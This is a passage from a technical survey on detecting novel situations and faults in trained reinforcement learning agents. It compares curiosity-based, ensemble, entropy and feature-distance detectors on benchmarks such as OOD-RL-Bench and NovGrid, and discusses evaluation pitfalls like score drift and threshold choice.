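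Most of the evidence for the cosine target concerns how much reward agents earn with the improved bonus. Averaged over 18 sets of robot recordings, it raised the normalised reward from 82.5 to 87.8. The evidence for other variants, such as the one in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024), is also mostly about reward. A better bonus probably separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better, but reward does not measure false alarms or detection delay.

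### Tests on trained agents

Few studies have directly tested counts or RND as alarms on a trained, frozen agent. The eight detectors in OOD-RL-Bench include disagreement among dynamics models, but neither counts nor RND. The later comparison by Mittag and colleagues reports both kinds of curiosity score. The table gives the *AUPRC*, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds. The best possible value is 1. The figures are matched for time and averaged over four kinds of anomaly at five levels of severity.

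| Score | LunarLander | Acrobot | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of one dynamics model | 0.881 | 0.920 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Disagreement among dynamics models | 0.835 | 0.823 | 0.900 | 0.909 |
| Mahalanobis distance, for comparison | 0.755 | 0.656 | 0.892 | 0.911 |

Prediction error did best on all four tasks. Disagreement clearly beat Mahalanobis distance on the first two, but the two performed about equally on the two running robots, even though disagreement requires several trained networks. Mittag and colleagues fitted these models to clean episodes after training. The results therefore support this type of score for detecting novelty, but they do not show that a bonus left over from training would work as well.

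Other studies use curiosity to notice changes while the agent is still learning. Steinparz and colleagues add the prediction errors for observations and rewards to the agent's reward, which encourages it to explore the affected places again after the world changes. An agent that failed completely after its observations changed became much more stable with this bonus. They measured how well the agent recovered, not when it detected the change. *Using Curiosity for an Even Representation of Tasks* (2023) comes closer to detection by filtering the curiosity signal to find when a task changes, such as when a simulated pendulum gets a new length. Those changes come at least 50,000 steps apart, so the filter has far more time than a monitor has during a lander's descent.

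Robots that learn from demonstrations have used RND more directly as a monitor. In *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024), for example, an expert takes control when the RND score is high, and the robot regains control only after a set number of consecutive familiar frames.

### Short-term decisions

When Müller and colleagues proposed reusing these bonuses, they added that the methods "only explore the consequences of short-term decisions". Burda and colleagues had found a similar limit in RND. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the agent must leave two easier doors shut and save the keys. RND encouraged the agent to find out what nearby objects do, but it gave too little reward for saving keys, and the agent rarely found that strategy.

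A monitor has a similar problem. Using a key on the wrong door is a familiar action in a familiar room, so it gets a low novelty score. The mistake becomes apparent only much later, when the agent reaches the last doors without a key. This limitation is less serious for a monitor than for an explorer, which has to plan its way to distant novelty, but it still matters when a fallback needs time to work.

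Burda and colleagues' agent already includes a possible remedy. A separate output of its value network estimates the total bonus that the agent will collect in future, and a high estimate could warn of unfamiliar states ahead. The designer would have to refit this output to the frozen bonus, because it was trained on a bonus that kept shrinking. Even after refitting, it would predict only the novelty that the agent's own choices lead to under training conditions, so it could not predict a sudden engine failure.

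## Novelty read from the policy and value networks

Few deep reinforcement learning agents finish training with an exploration bonus that a monitor could reuse, but all of them have a network that chooses their actions. A monitor can read this network's action probabilities, value estimates, and *features*, the activations of the last hidden layer, which the network combines to produce its outputs.

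Not every agent has all three. The lander's deep Q-network estimates values but gives no action probabilities. An *actor-critic* agent has an actor, which gives each action a probability, and a critic, which estimates future reward.

The network usually computes all of these from the current observation alone. A score based on them therefore misses readings whose only fault is that they arrive late, just as the image detectors do. It also cannot detect a change in gravity until the craft has moved somewhere unusual. Agents that have a memory or take several recent frames as input partly avoid this limitation.

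### Disagreement about value

A low value estimate may be accurate, so disagreement among several estimates is a better sign of novelty. Suppose five estimates for the lander's next action are 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82 in a familiar state, and 45, 60, 80, 95 and 120 in an unfamiliar one. The average is 80 in both states, but the variance is 2 in the familiar state and 690 in the unfamiliar one.

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared ways of producing such estimates. Their agent learned to cross a 12-by-4 grid from a random start in the left half, past some walls, to a target in the right half. In the test, the agent started in the right half and the target was in the left.

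One kind of network used Monte Carlo dropout, with ten passes and 5% of units switched off in each. The other was *bootstrapped*, with ten output heads on top of shared hidden layers. Each training example reached each head with probability 0.2, so the heads learned from different samples. An example trained two heads on average, and about one in nine trained none.

With bootstrapped heads, average uncertainty fell as the agent learned, and it stayed higher in the swapped grid than in the normal one throughout 10,000 training episodes. With dropout, uncertainty sometimes rose during training, and at some stages it was lower in the swapped grid than in the normal one. *Concrete dropout*, in which the network learns its own dropout rates, did not fix this.

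The test was easy because the target in every swapped episode lay on a side where it had never been in training. A rule that checked the target's position would have separated the two grids perfectly. The heads' success is therefore only modest evidence in their favor, but dropout's failure to detect such an obvious change counts heavily against it. The results are also averages over whole episodes, so they do not show the false-positive rate for single steps.

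The follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), derived a threshold from the uncertainty on training data. It again found ensembles reliable and concrete dropout unreliable. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's benchmark is a partial exception, since dropout beat ensembles there on Pendulum. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), on controlling power networks, gives a likely reason why ensembles are generally more reliable. Dropout produces variations on one trained network, whereas separately trained networks can settle on quite different solutions. The method in that paper uses both dropout and an ensemble.

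When heads share hidden layers, those layers can turn an unfamiliar state into familiar features, so all ten heads agree. Sedlmeier and colleagues also tried adding the output of a fixed random network to the heads. Each head learns to cancel this output in states the agent visits, but training doesn't make the heads cancel it in the same way elsewhere. The addition widened the gap between the two grids.

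A designer can also train the disagreement deliberately. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, trained several critics on data from a normal simulator and from one with randomised physical properties. On the normal data, each critic $Q_i$ learns to match its usual target $y_i$, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. On the randomised data, the loss includes the penalty

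$$\lambda \sum_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{(Q_i(s,a)-y_i)^2}{2\delta^2}\right),$$

which is largest when a critic matches its target and falls to about 1% of that when the critic misses by $3\delta$. The critics should then agree in normal conditions and disagree in randomised ones.

Before deployment, the designer runs the critics on a small set of recordings from the real conditions. If the variance of their value estimates exceeds a threshold, training continues with wider randomisation. Danesh and colleagues report reliable detection on simulated robots and a four-legged robot. But the penalty pushes each critic away from its own target rather than from the other critics, so their errors could all be in the same direction. Like disagreement among dynamics models, the variance would also not reveal changed outcomes in familiar states.

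### Entropy of the action probabilities

Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, used the randomness of the policy's choice as the score:

$$H(\pi(s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s).$$

The entropy of a policy's action probabilities can serve as a novelty signal. With four actions, it is 0 when the policy puts all its probability on one action and 1.39 nats when every action is equally likely. The rationale is that training concentrates probability on fewer actions in familiar states, so high entropy should mark unfamiliar ones. This method needs no extra model, but like softmax confidence it gives false alarms when several actions are equally good. Designers also often add an entropy bonus during training to encourage exploration, which raises the entropy in familiar states, where it should be low.

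Their test used CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels in which the agent must avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. They trained 40 agents for 2.5 million steps, each on its own four levels, and kept the eight that reached the maximum return. The detectors then had to distinguish frames of the training levels from frames of newly generated ones.

| Detector | Median AUROC over eight agents |
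|---|---|
| Entropy of the policy after its first update | 0.74 |
| Entropy of the final policy | 0.63 |
| Autoencoder on the frames | 0.65 |
| Two detectors trained against generated outliers | 0.69 and 0.65 |

The final policy, the one that would be deployed, gave the worst detector, with AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.76. The best detector came from the policy after the first of 150 training updates, about 17,000 steps of play. To use it, a designer would have to keep that barely trained copy alongside the final policy only as a monitor.

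This fits poorly with the reasoning behind the method, because entropy fell during training, as predicted, yet detection got worse. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the images and later concentrates on those that matter for its score. Another possible explanation is that the final policy is confident in new levels because running right is usually correct there too. Three of the four authors later worked on the critique by Müller and colleagues, which includes this test among those it considers unrealistic.

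### Distance from familiar features

The per-action Mahalanobis detector described earlier, which Zhang et al. later named MDX, uses the features themselves. It first compresses the 512 features to 50 numbers with *principal component analysis*, which keeps the directions in which the recorded features vary most. It then raises an alarm if a frame's distance to the nearest action's mean exceeds 67.5. About 5% of clean frames should exceed this threshold if the features are Gaussian.

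The theoretical motive for the Gaussian assumption is that if the features for each action were Gaussian with one shared covariance, the probability of an action given the features would have exactly the form of a softmax policy. But a softmax policy does not imply Gaussian features, and Zhang et al. drop the shared covariance, so only experiments can justify the threshold.

The table gives the percentage of frames that the plain and robust versions labelled correctly at the smallest noise and the smallest adversarial change tested in each game. As before, guessing scores 50%.

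| Agent's game | Random noise, plain / robust | Adversarial change, plain / robust | Frames from another game, plain / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 51.6 / 63.2 | 88.3 / 90.8 | 50.3 / 89.0 (Space Invaders) |
| Space Invaders | 50.9 / 72.9 | 94.4 / 95.5 | 51.1 / 80.5 (Breakout) |
| Fishing Derby | 50.4 / 90.1 | 99.4 / 99.2 | 50.0 / 94.5 (Enduro) |
| Tutankham | 49.9 / 79.8 | 92.5 / 94.7 | 99.1 / 94.9 (Enduro) |

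The plain version detected tiny adversarial changes far better than much larger random noise. This makes sense because the adversary chooses its change to push the policy towards its least likely action, which it can only do by changing the features. Random noise may leave the action and most of the features unchanged. Frames from a completely different game often went undetected too. The compression may partly explain this, since it discards directions in which features hardly vary during normal play, and frames from another game might differ from normal ones in those directions.

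The robust version did much better on noise and foreign frames, but some of the gain may come from a threshold that flags more frames overall. On the racing game Enduro, it had the same 95.9% accuracy on five kinds of abnormal frame, probably because it caught every abnormal frame and wrongly flagged about 8% of clean ones. By the same reasoning, the plain version flagged about 1% of clean frames. Accuracy at one threshold cannot distinguish a better novelty score from a threshold that flags more frames, so a comparison by AUROC would have been more informative.

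### Reading specific facts from the features

Recent work tests whether a trained agent's features encode particular facts, often with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a network's activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) probes an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The probes predict which squares the agent will step on and which way it will push each box, and together these predictions reveal a plan. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes driving policies for their predictions about surrounding vehicles. A monitor could compare such plans and predictions with what happens next, which entropy and feature distance don't take into account.

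*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) breaks the features of game-playing agents into a larger set of mostly inactive components and matches these to concepts such as the shape the agent selected. Its training also rewards components that help reconstruct the agent's action scores, so it favours those that already affect behaviour. These studies aim to explain agents rather than flag problems, although *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses such components to detect failures in robot models that combine vision, language and action.

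A probe's accuracy needs careful reading. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which tests whether training on rewards makes a policy's features track a hidden state, measures

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority}}{1-\text{majority}},$$

where "majority" is the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent state. If an agent spends 90% of its time in one state, a probe with 95% accuracy has a recovery of only 0.5. The paper also warns that a probe may do well merely because the agent keeps to a few states. A probe that reads the features correctly on familiar routes may therefore fail in the unfamiliar states where a monitor needs it.

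### The generalisation–detection dilemma

Designers want a policy that behaves sensibly when irrelevant details change, and a monitor that detects when something has changed. Müller and colleagues call the conflict between these goals the *generalisation–detection dilemma*. Several training methods are designed to make a network insensitive to detail. *Domain randomisation* trains it in many varied versions of the environment. Methods based on *bisimulation* train it to treat two states alike if they lead to similar rewards and next states.

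Their example is an autonomous car that might ignore signs of a forest fire in the landscape because its only goal is to drive along a highway from one place to another. Suppose the network computes the same features for the ordinary scene $o$ and the smoky scene $o'$, so that $f(o') = f(o)$. The action probabilities, the heads on shared layers and the distance to the nearest action's mean depend on the scene only through $f$, so none of these scores changes. In the earlier example of ice far from the pad, the agent's data contained no trace of the change, but here the camera records the smoke and the network discards it.

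Whether the network discards information about smoke depends on its training. If nothing like smoke ever appeared, the network was never trained to ignore it. In a plain network layer, for instance, the weight on an input that is always zero receives no updates and keeps its random starting value. The first smoke could then push the features to unusual values and raise the score. But if the car trained in varied haze, fog and cloud, the network probably learned to ignore grey patches near the horizon, and smoke looks much like them. The dilemma should therefore be worst for the policies with the most thorough robustness training.

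While the fire stays away from the road, the car's rewards and driving conditions are unchanged, so the true values of its actions need not change. This also undermines an argument by Danesh and colleagues that any change in the environment's parameters outside the training range must change the true value of some action, and that their critics' variance will reliably detect this.

Existing experiments only partly support the dilemma. The CoinRun detector got worse as the policy improved, and the plain feature detector mostly missed changes that probably left the action alone. But the robust version found many of those changes in the same features, so the network had not erased them. A direct test would train policies with increasing amounts of randomisation and measure detection at each level. Müller and colleagues left this question open.

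A good reply to the dilemma is that ignoring harmless change is useful. A highway is full of harmless novelty, such as new billboards and strange clouds, and a detector run on the raw camera images would flag much of it. Haider and colleagues found it difficult in practice to tell harmless unfamiliar events from unsafe ones. A score based on the features does some of this sorting automatically, because unchanged features mean an unchanged action. If that action is still right, the detector is correct not to flag the change.

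With the fire, the old action may not be right. The car should perhaps turn off or warn someone, but its reward never covered that. This is why Müller and colleagues connect the dilemma to badly specified goals: the network drops what is irrelevant to its reward, including things that people care about and the reward leaves out. They propose that the agent should generalise and still report the novelty. One way to do this is to run a detector on the features and a separate one on the observations:

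| Observation score | Feature score | Likely situation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Familiar conditions |
| High | Low | A new scene that the network treats as familiar, such as a billboard or the fire |
| Low | High | A small change with a large effect on the policy, such as an adversarial one |
| High | High | A new scene that also changes how the network responds |

The second row still includes both the billboard and the fire, so somebody has to specify which changes to ignore. But when only the observation detector raises an alarm, the system could notify a person instead of stopping the car, which would make a false alarm less disruptive.

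### Access to the network

All of these methods need some access to the agent's internals. Entropy needs only the action probabilities, feature distance needs the activations, and bootstrapped heads and deliberately diverse critics need control over training. Müller and colleagues point out that a robot manufacturer may refuse access to the network to protect its product. A monitor then has only the states, actions and next states.

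Where the network's internals are accessible, these signals take little extra computation, because the policy already computes its probabilities and features. They may also be more relevant to failure, which is the reason *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) gives for measuring novelty in the policy's internal representation instead of in raw observations. However, the signals are specific to one network, so the designer has to refit a feature detector after retraining, even if the task and the robot are the same. *ActProbe* (2026) found that the internal features of generative robot policies mix the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour, which limits how well a detector transfers to other tasks.

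A monitor outside the network can detect a delayed sensor or altered gravity in familiar states by comparing each command with its result. The detectors that Mittag and colleagues compared use these commands and results. In a rare direct comparison on the same CoinRun agents, the entropy of the final policy did slightly worse than detectors that used only the frames. That result covers one game and the simplest internal signal, so it is unclear whether the network's features would have done better.

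## How detectors are tested, and which do best

Direct comparisons like the one on CoinRun are rare, and most research groups have built their own tests. Real faults are scarce, and logs seldom show exactly when they began, so researchers use *fault injection*. They run a trained policy in a simulator, introduce a chosen fault at a known step, and label every later step as anomalous. They then use those labels to compute an AUROC or a detection delay.

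### Two ways to inject a fault

Testers can add a fault by editing the recording of a clean episode, or by disturbing the simulator during the episode, in which case the policy reacts to the fault. Suppose the fault is random noise on the lander's tilt reading. In an edited recording, the reading jumps about while the craft descends calmly, because the policy received the true readings. With a live fault, the policy fires the side engines to correct tilts that do not exist, and the craft starts to sway.

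Editing faults into a recorded flight log lets every detector score the same flight and leaves an exact clean copy for comparison. This does not work for faults in the engines or the physics. If a failed engine were edited into the log, for example, the recorded positions would no longer match what the engines did. Editing works only partly for sensor faults, because a real broken sensor also misleads the policy during the flight.

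Danesh and Fern inject all their faults while the agent is acting. Each fault starts at a random step and lasts until the end of the episode. Four affect the sensors: random noise, a reading stuck at zero, a reading multiplied by a constant, and noise that slowly grows. The other four change the dynamics: wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, and altered parts such as a longer pole or a weaker engine. They recorded 10,000 clean episodes for each of seven tasks and 1,000 episodes for each fault. They chose faults that would not make the agent fall or crash soon afterwards, because a crash is trivial to detect and a warning is useful only before it.

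### Nine faults and eight detectors on the lander

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues published in July 2026, uses both forms of injection. It tests eight detectors on the lander, with 20 faulty episodes for each of nine faults. Six appeared in earlier sections: Mahalanobis distance, a density estimate, an autoencoder, ensemble disagreement, PEDM and CUSUM. The seventh, listed in the table as "window statistics", computes statistics such as means and slopes over a short window of recent readings. The eighth, *Lyapunov divergence*, measures how quickly a flight moves away from the most similar stretch of a clean flight.

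The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. The delay is the average number of steps before that detector's first alarm, and a delay of 334 means it raised no alarm.

| Fault | What it does | Injection | Best detector | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Adds random noise to every reading | Edited | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Dropout | Sets readings to zero at random | Edited | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
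| Shuffling | Mixes up some readings in time | Edited | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | Shifts and widens the distribution of readings | Edited | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Sensor delay | Replaces each reading with one from up to ten steps earlier | Edited | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Stuck engine | Repeats an old engine command | Live | Density estimate | 0.919 | 45.3 |
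| Scaled movement | Enlarges every change of state | Live | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Gradual drift | Does the same, building up over 200 steps | Live | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Action-dependent dynamics | Enlarges changes only when the policy fires the main engine | Live | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

The first four faults are nearly solved, at least at this strength. The lander's readings normally change smoothly, so noise on all eight immediately makes a window of ten or twenty steps look irregular. Sensor delay is much harder to detect. PEDM would have to raise an alarm on 85% of clean steps to catch 95% of the delayed ones.

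The action-dependent fault has the lowest score, but the labels may be partly responsible. The benchmark labels every step after the onset as anomalous, although the fault acts only when the main engine fires. Let $q$ be the share of steps on which it does. Suppose a detector scores all of those steps above every clean step and cannot tell the other steps from clean ones. Its AUROC is then

$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot 0.5 = 0.5 + \tfrac{q}{2}.$$

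If the engine fires on 27% of steps, the result is 0.635, almost exactly PEDM's score. So PEDM may have done about as well on this fault as a detector that judges single steps can. A live fault also takes the craft to new places, which would raise that limit somewhat.

The strength of a fault matters as much as its kind. Mittag and colleagues varied the factor by which the lander's movements grow and scored PEDM each time:

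| Every change of state multiplied by | AUROC of PEDM | Clean steps that raise an alarm when 95% of anomalous steps do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.608 | 70% |
| 1.3 | 0.714 | 56% |
| 1.6 | 0.826 | 40% |
| 1.9 | 0.882 | 29% |
| 2.2 | 0.927 | 17% |

PEDM's headline score of 0.927 thus comes from a test in which the lander's every movement was more than doubled. At an increase of 15%, which is closer to what wear or a new payload might cause, PEDM does little better than guessing.

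Averaged over the nine faults, PEDM had the best AUROC, at 0.874, and window statistics came second, at 0.839. But window statistics raised alarms sooner, after 49 steps on average, while PEDM, with its very high threshold, took 272. On the scaled movements, window statistics had an AUROC of 0.899, only slightly below PEDM's, and its alarm came after 27 steps instead of 297. The craft makes 50 decisions a second, so the alarm came more than five seconds earlier.

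### Drifting scores and clean twins

Many of these scores rise or fall during a normal flight. The obvious way to compute an AUROC is to compare the steps after the fault with the steps before it in the same episode. But if a detector's scores tend to rise, the later steps will look anomalous whether or not anything has gone wrong.

Suppose a detector gives six steps of a clean flight the scores 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.7, and we pretend that a fault began at the fourth step. Every "anomalous" score is higher than every "normal" one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1, although there was no fault. Danesh and Fern, and Nasvytis and colleagues, start the fault at a random step, but this does not fix the problem, because the steps after the onset still come later, when the scores are higher.

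The matched-time comparison replaces the earlier steps with a clean twin, an episode from the same random seed without the fault. In the example, the scores 1.4, 1.6 and 1.7 are now compared with the twin's 1.4, 1.6 and 1.7, so the AUROC is 0.5, as it should be. If a real fault raises each score by 0.15, the faulty scores become 1.55, 1.75 and 1.85. These are higher than the twin's in seven of nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Drift alone can no longer look like a detection, but it still blurs the result, because the AUROC pools all the steps even though each faulty step scored higher than its own twin step.

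On the lander, the correction was large for some detectors. Lyapunov divergence had an average AUROC of 0.90 when Mittag and colleagues compared steps within an episode, but 0.54 when they compared against clean twins. The higher score mostly reflected how late in the flight each step came, and the detector reached 0.81 even on clean flights with pretend labels. PEDM's AUROC fell less, from 0.935 to 0.874.

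A simpler correction takes a detector's AUROC, subtracts the AUROC it gets on clean flights with pretend labels, and adds 0.5. For PEDM that gives about 0.935 − 0.675 + 0.5 = 0.76, far below its matched-time score. This correction underrates good detectors because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the contributions of drift and real detection are not additive. Mittag and colleagues use the corrected figure only as a diagnostic.

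After a live fault, the faulty flight and its clean twin diverge, so the comparison includes the fault and all its consequences. That seems right for a monitor, which can use any evidence, but a high score doesn't mean that the detector has identified the cause. A deployed lander also has no clean twin, so drift can still cause false alarms.

### Fifteen detectors on six tasks

The July results came from one policy on one task. In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors on six tasks: the lander, Acrobot, the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, and a simplified version of Breakout. They trained ten policies for each task and repeated the whole procedure for each policy, including recording clean episodes and fitting detectors. They counted each policy as one observation because episodes from the same policy resemble each other, and counting them separately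 would make the results look more certain than they are.

They also chose the strength of each fault without looking at any detector's results, because a researcher who tries several strengths and keeps the one where the detectors differ most can unintentionally favour a method. They ran each fault at many strengths on a pilot policy and measured how much the data changed, for example how far the faulty states lay from those of the clean twin. They then picked five levels, at roughly 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect the fault could produce.

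The table gives averages over the six tasks and five levels. The false-positive column shows the share of clean steps that raise an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of anomalous steps.

| Detector | AUROC | False positives | Delay in steps | Time per transition (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 13% | 11 | 1.7 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22% | 12 | 222 |
| Prediction error of one dynamics model | 0.911 | 24% | 12 | 0.6 |
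| DEXTER | 0.905 | 21% | 46 | 18,439 |
| DEXTER+C | 0.900 | 29% | 132 | 18,439 |
| Window statistics | 0.898 | 22% | 39 | 14 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 35% | 27 | 2.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 39% | 53 | 0.04 |
| CUSUM | 0.740 | 51% | 183 | 2.6 |
| Density estimate | 0.715 | 61% | 47 | 38 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 83% | 225 | 15 |

The four detectors left out of the table are an autoencoder and three variants of ACTI, the detector that compares forward and backward dynamics models. Two of the variants, ACTI without the action and ACTI with an added term for unfamiliar states, placed second and third.

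Methods that need little compute do well in these tests. One small dynamics model scored within 0.006 of PEDM and took less than 1/300 of the scoring time. Window statistics scored within 0.007 of DEXTER, which computes far more statistics and takes about 1,300 times as long.

Detectors differ most on weak faults. At the lowest of the five levels, ACTI scored 0.923, PEDM 0.827 and DEXTER 0.780, while at the upper levels the leading detectors were within 0.01 or 0.02 of each other. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026), which studies planning with a frozen world model, reports the same pattern over 254 shifts. Any statistic could detect strong shifts easily. On the weakest shifts, the overall size of the prediction error gave an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.60. The paper's own score did better by measuring errors in the directions in which weak shifts push the model's predictions. A benchmark of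 mostly strong faults will therefore rank detectors by small, unimportant differences.

The comparison also repeated the check on clean episodes with fake anomaly labels. Eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to detect an anomaly in flights that had none. These included ACTI and PEDM, which had the highest AUROCs in the table, so a within-episode comparison would have overstated their performance.

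### How far to trust the ranking

The ranking is based on four faults. Mittag and colleagues screened all nine faults from July on each of the six tasks, 54 combinations in total. They dropped any combination in which, for example, the effect shrank as the fault got stronger or the simulation became unstable. That left 39 combinations, and only sensor noise, dropout, the regime switch and the stuck actuator passed on every task. Three of these four are edits to recorded readings, so the policy never reacted to them. The researchers first required six faults per task, but lowered this to four before running any detector, because six proved impossible.

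Sensor delay and action-dependent dynamics, the two faults that were hardest to detect on the lander in July, each failed the screening on four of the six tasks. The effect of delay shrank at higher strengths on Acrobot and all three running or walking robots. This is probably because a gait repeats, so a delay of a whole stride puts the readings back in step. Dropping such combinations of fault and task makes the five levels meaningful, but it also removes difficult cases, which raises the average AUROCs.

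The 15 combinations that passed on only some tasks allow a rougher comparison. ACTI and related detectors came first in ten, and PEDM in two. When the lander's sensor was delayed, PEDM reached 0.733 and ACTI about 0.68. On Acrobot's action-dependent fault, no detector exceeded 0.65. On the same kind of fault in Breakout, ACTI reached 0.894 and PEDM 0.600, perhaps because a 20-step average carries the high scores over to the unaltered steps in between.

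ACTI also had two advantages over its rivals, which ran largely as their inventors described them. It used averaging over 20 steps and calibration by time step, which requires 20 additional clean episodes. A single forward dynamics model scored 0.911 without this extra processing, while ACTI's forward half, a nearly identical detector, scored about 0.960 with it. PEDM would probably gain from the same processing, and the table doesn't show whether ACTI would still beat it, so the result is better evidence for averaging and calibration than for ACTI itself.

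Another reason for caution is that the same team wrote both the benchmark and the winning detector, which is normal in the field. Danesh and Fern's detector did best on their own tests. According to Nasvytis and colleagues, PEDM tied with it on those tests and beat it on almost all of the new tests introduced with PEDM. DEXTER then beat PEDM on the tests introduced with DEXTER. The July version of OOD-RL-Bench is an exception because it compared only existing methods, and PEDM did best.

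Mittag and colleagues took more precautions than most. They fixed their three main comparisons before seeing any results, and they reported that the idea behind their own detector added nothing. They have also released the faults publicly, which makes it easier for later detectors to overfit them, and they recommend testing on kinds of fault that the designer has not seen. Zollicoffer and colleagues say they took another precaution in their Atari and robot experiments, which was to finish the detector before choosing the tests.

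The delays need the most careful reading, because nearly all the detectors used a threshold that about 5% of clean steps exceed. That is about 25 steps with an alarm in a clean 500-step episode, and 50 in the 1,000-step episodes of the simulated robots. If false alarms came in runs of 25 steps, as in the earlier example, about 64% of clean 500-step episodes would contain at least one, which few operators would accept.

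Such a low threshold also shortens the measured delay by chance, because a false alarm soon after the fault counts as a detection. A detector that raised alarms on a random 5% of steps would raise its first about 19 steps after the fault began. ACTI's 11 steps and PEDM's 12 are only moderately better than that. Real scores cluster, so the delay by chance is usually longer than 19 steps, and Lyapunov divergence took 225 steps at the same false-alarm rate. Measuring the delay on the clean twins would show how much of each detector's result is due to chance.

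DEXTER+C's threshold, by contrast, limits the number of clean *episodes* with an alarm. Its delay of 132 steps comes with fewer interruptions, so comparing it with PEDM's 12 is misleading. PEDM's average delay was 272 steps in July, with a threshold at the highest clean score, and 12 steps in November, with a threshold that 5% of clean steps exceed. The tasks and faults also differed, but a change that large must come mostly from the threshold.

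### Why DEXTER beat PEDM elsewhere

In the November table, PEDM is slightly ahead of DEXTER, while Nasvytis and colleagues found DEXTER far ahead on noise that is correlated in time. The results are compatible because the tests contain different faults. Nasvytis and colleagues changed only the correlation of the noise, which none of the four November faults does. Noise, dropout and a regime switch all produce unusual individual steps, which one-step prediction detects.

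The November winner would probably miss correlated noise as well. If each prediction error stays its usual size, so does the average of 20. ACTI's lead over DEXTER therefore doesn't show which is better at detecting the faults DEXTER was built for.

The two papers are harder to reconcile on ordinary weak disturbances. Nasvytis and colleagues found DEXTER ahead of PEDM on nearly all their minor disturbances and behind on the severe ones. In the November paper, PEDM was ahead even at the weakest level. The kind of disturbance may again explain the difference. Nasvytis and colleagues' minor disturbances on Cartpole and Reacher were mostly small, lasting changes to the actions or the body, which barely affect a single prediction but may slowly change the pattern in a window of readings. The weak faults in the November paper were mostly errors in the readings themselves.

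Score drift is another possible explanation, since Nasvytis and colleagues compared steps within an episode. The November check is evidence against it, because the eight detectors that flagged anomalies in clean episodes included PEDM but not DEXTER. But the check's six tasks did not include Cartpole or Reacher, so scores may still have drifted on those two.

DEXTER beat PEDM on some November tasks, scoring 0.907 to 0.885 on the lander and 0.838 to 0.805 on Breakout. It won only three of the 15 extra combinations, all on Breakout. In that game, the detectors receive 128 numbers that randomly mix the pixels of four frames. With so many dimensions, even the best of PEDM's few dozen sampled predictions may rarely be close to the true next state.

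This suggests starting with one small dynamics model, averaging its scores and calibrating them by time step. A window-based detector is worth adding if faults such as a drifting sensor are likely. The thresholds should come from whole clean episodes, although the delays will then look much longer than those in the table.

### Tests in which the rules change

The faults above corrupt readings, commands or movements by some amount, but in a home or a game, novelty can also be a changed rule. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) provides eleven such changes for MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds with doors, keys and lava. In one, the blue key opens a door that the yellow key used to open. In others, lava becomes harmless, or the agent must give the pick-up command twice before it works.

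The benchmark's changes fall into three types, according to their effect on the best solution. A *barrier* makes it longer, a *shortcut* makes it shorter, and a *delta* alters it but keeps its length the same. Shortcuts are a problem for monitors because an agent that has learned to walk around lava, for example, will keep doing so after the lava becomes safe, and its experience will contain no trace of the change. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a thesis that also describes this benchmark, notes that the agent cannot see these novelties and has to run into them.

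Detection delay is usually measured from the step when the rule changes, which is unfair in such a world. Zollicoffer and colleagues measure it from the first step where the change is observable. They tested their world-model detector on changes from this set, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 when a door disappeared and 0.99 when the agent's actions changed meaning. It reached only 0.73 for a gap in the lava, where two rival detectors did about equally well. On the Atari game Boxing, it immediately detected an opponent with a swapped body, but a change that disabled one of the boxer's arms gave an AUROC of 0.71 and a delay of 53 steps. The swapped body is visible in a single frame, while the disabled arm may show only when the boxer tries to punch.

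Most work with these benchmarks doesn't measure detection. Balloch and colleagues measure how well an agent recovers after a change. Their example agent trained for 500,000 steps, then encountered the door with the changed key and needed about 300,000 more steps to settle at a reward of 0.8. They list measures of detection as future work. Wibowo changes one part of a grid world at a time, for instance by making the obstacles move, and tracks how often three learning methods still succeed.

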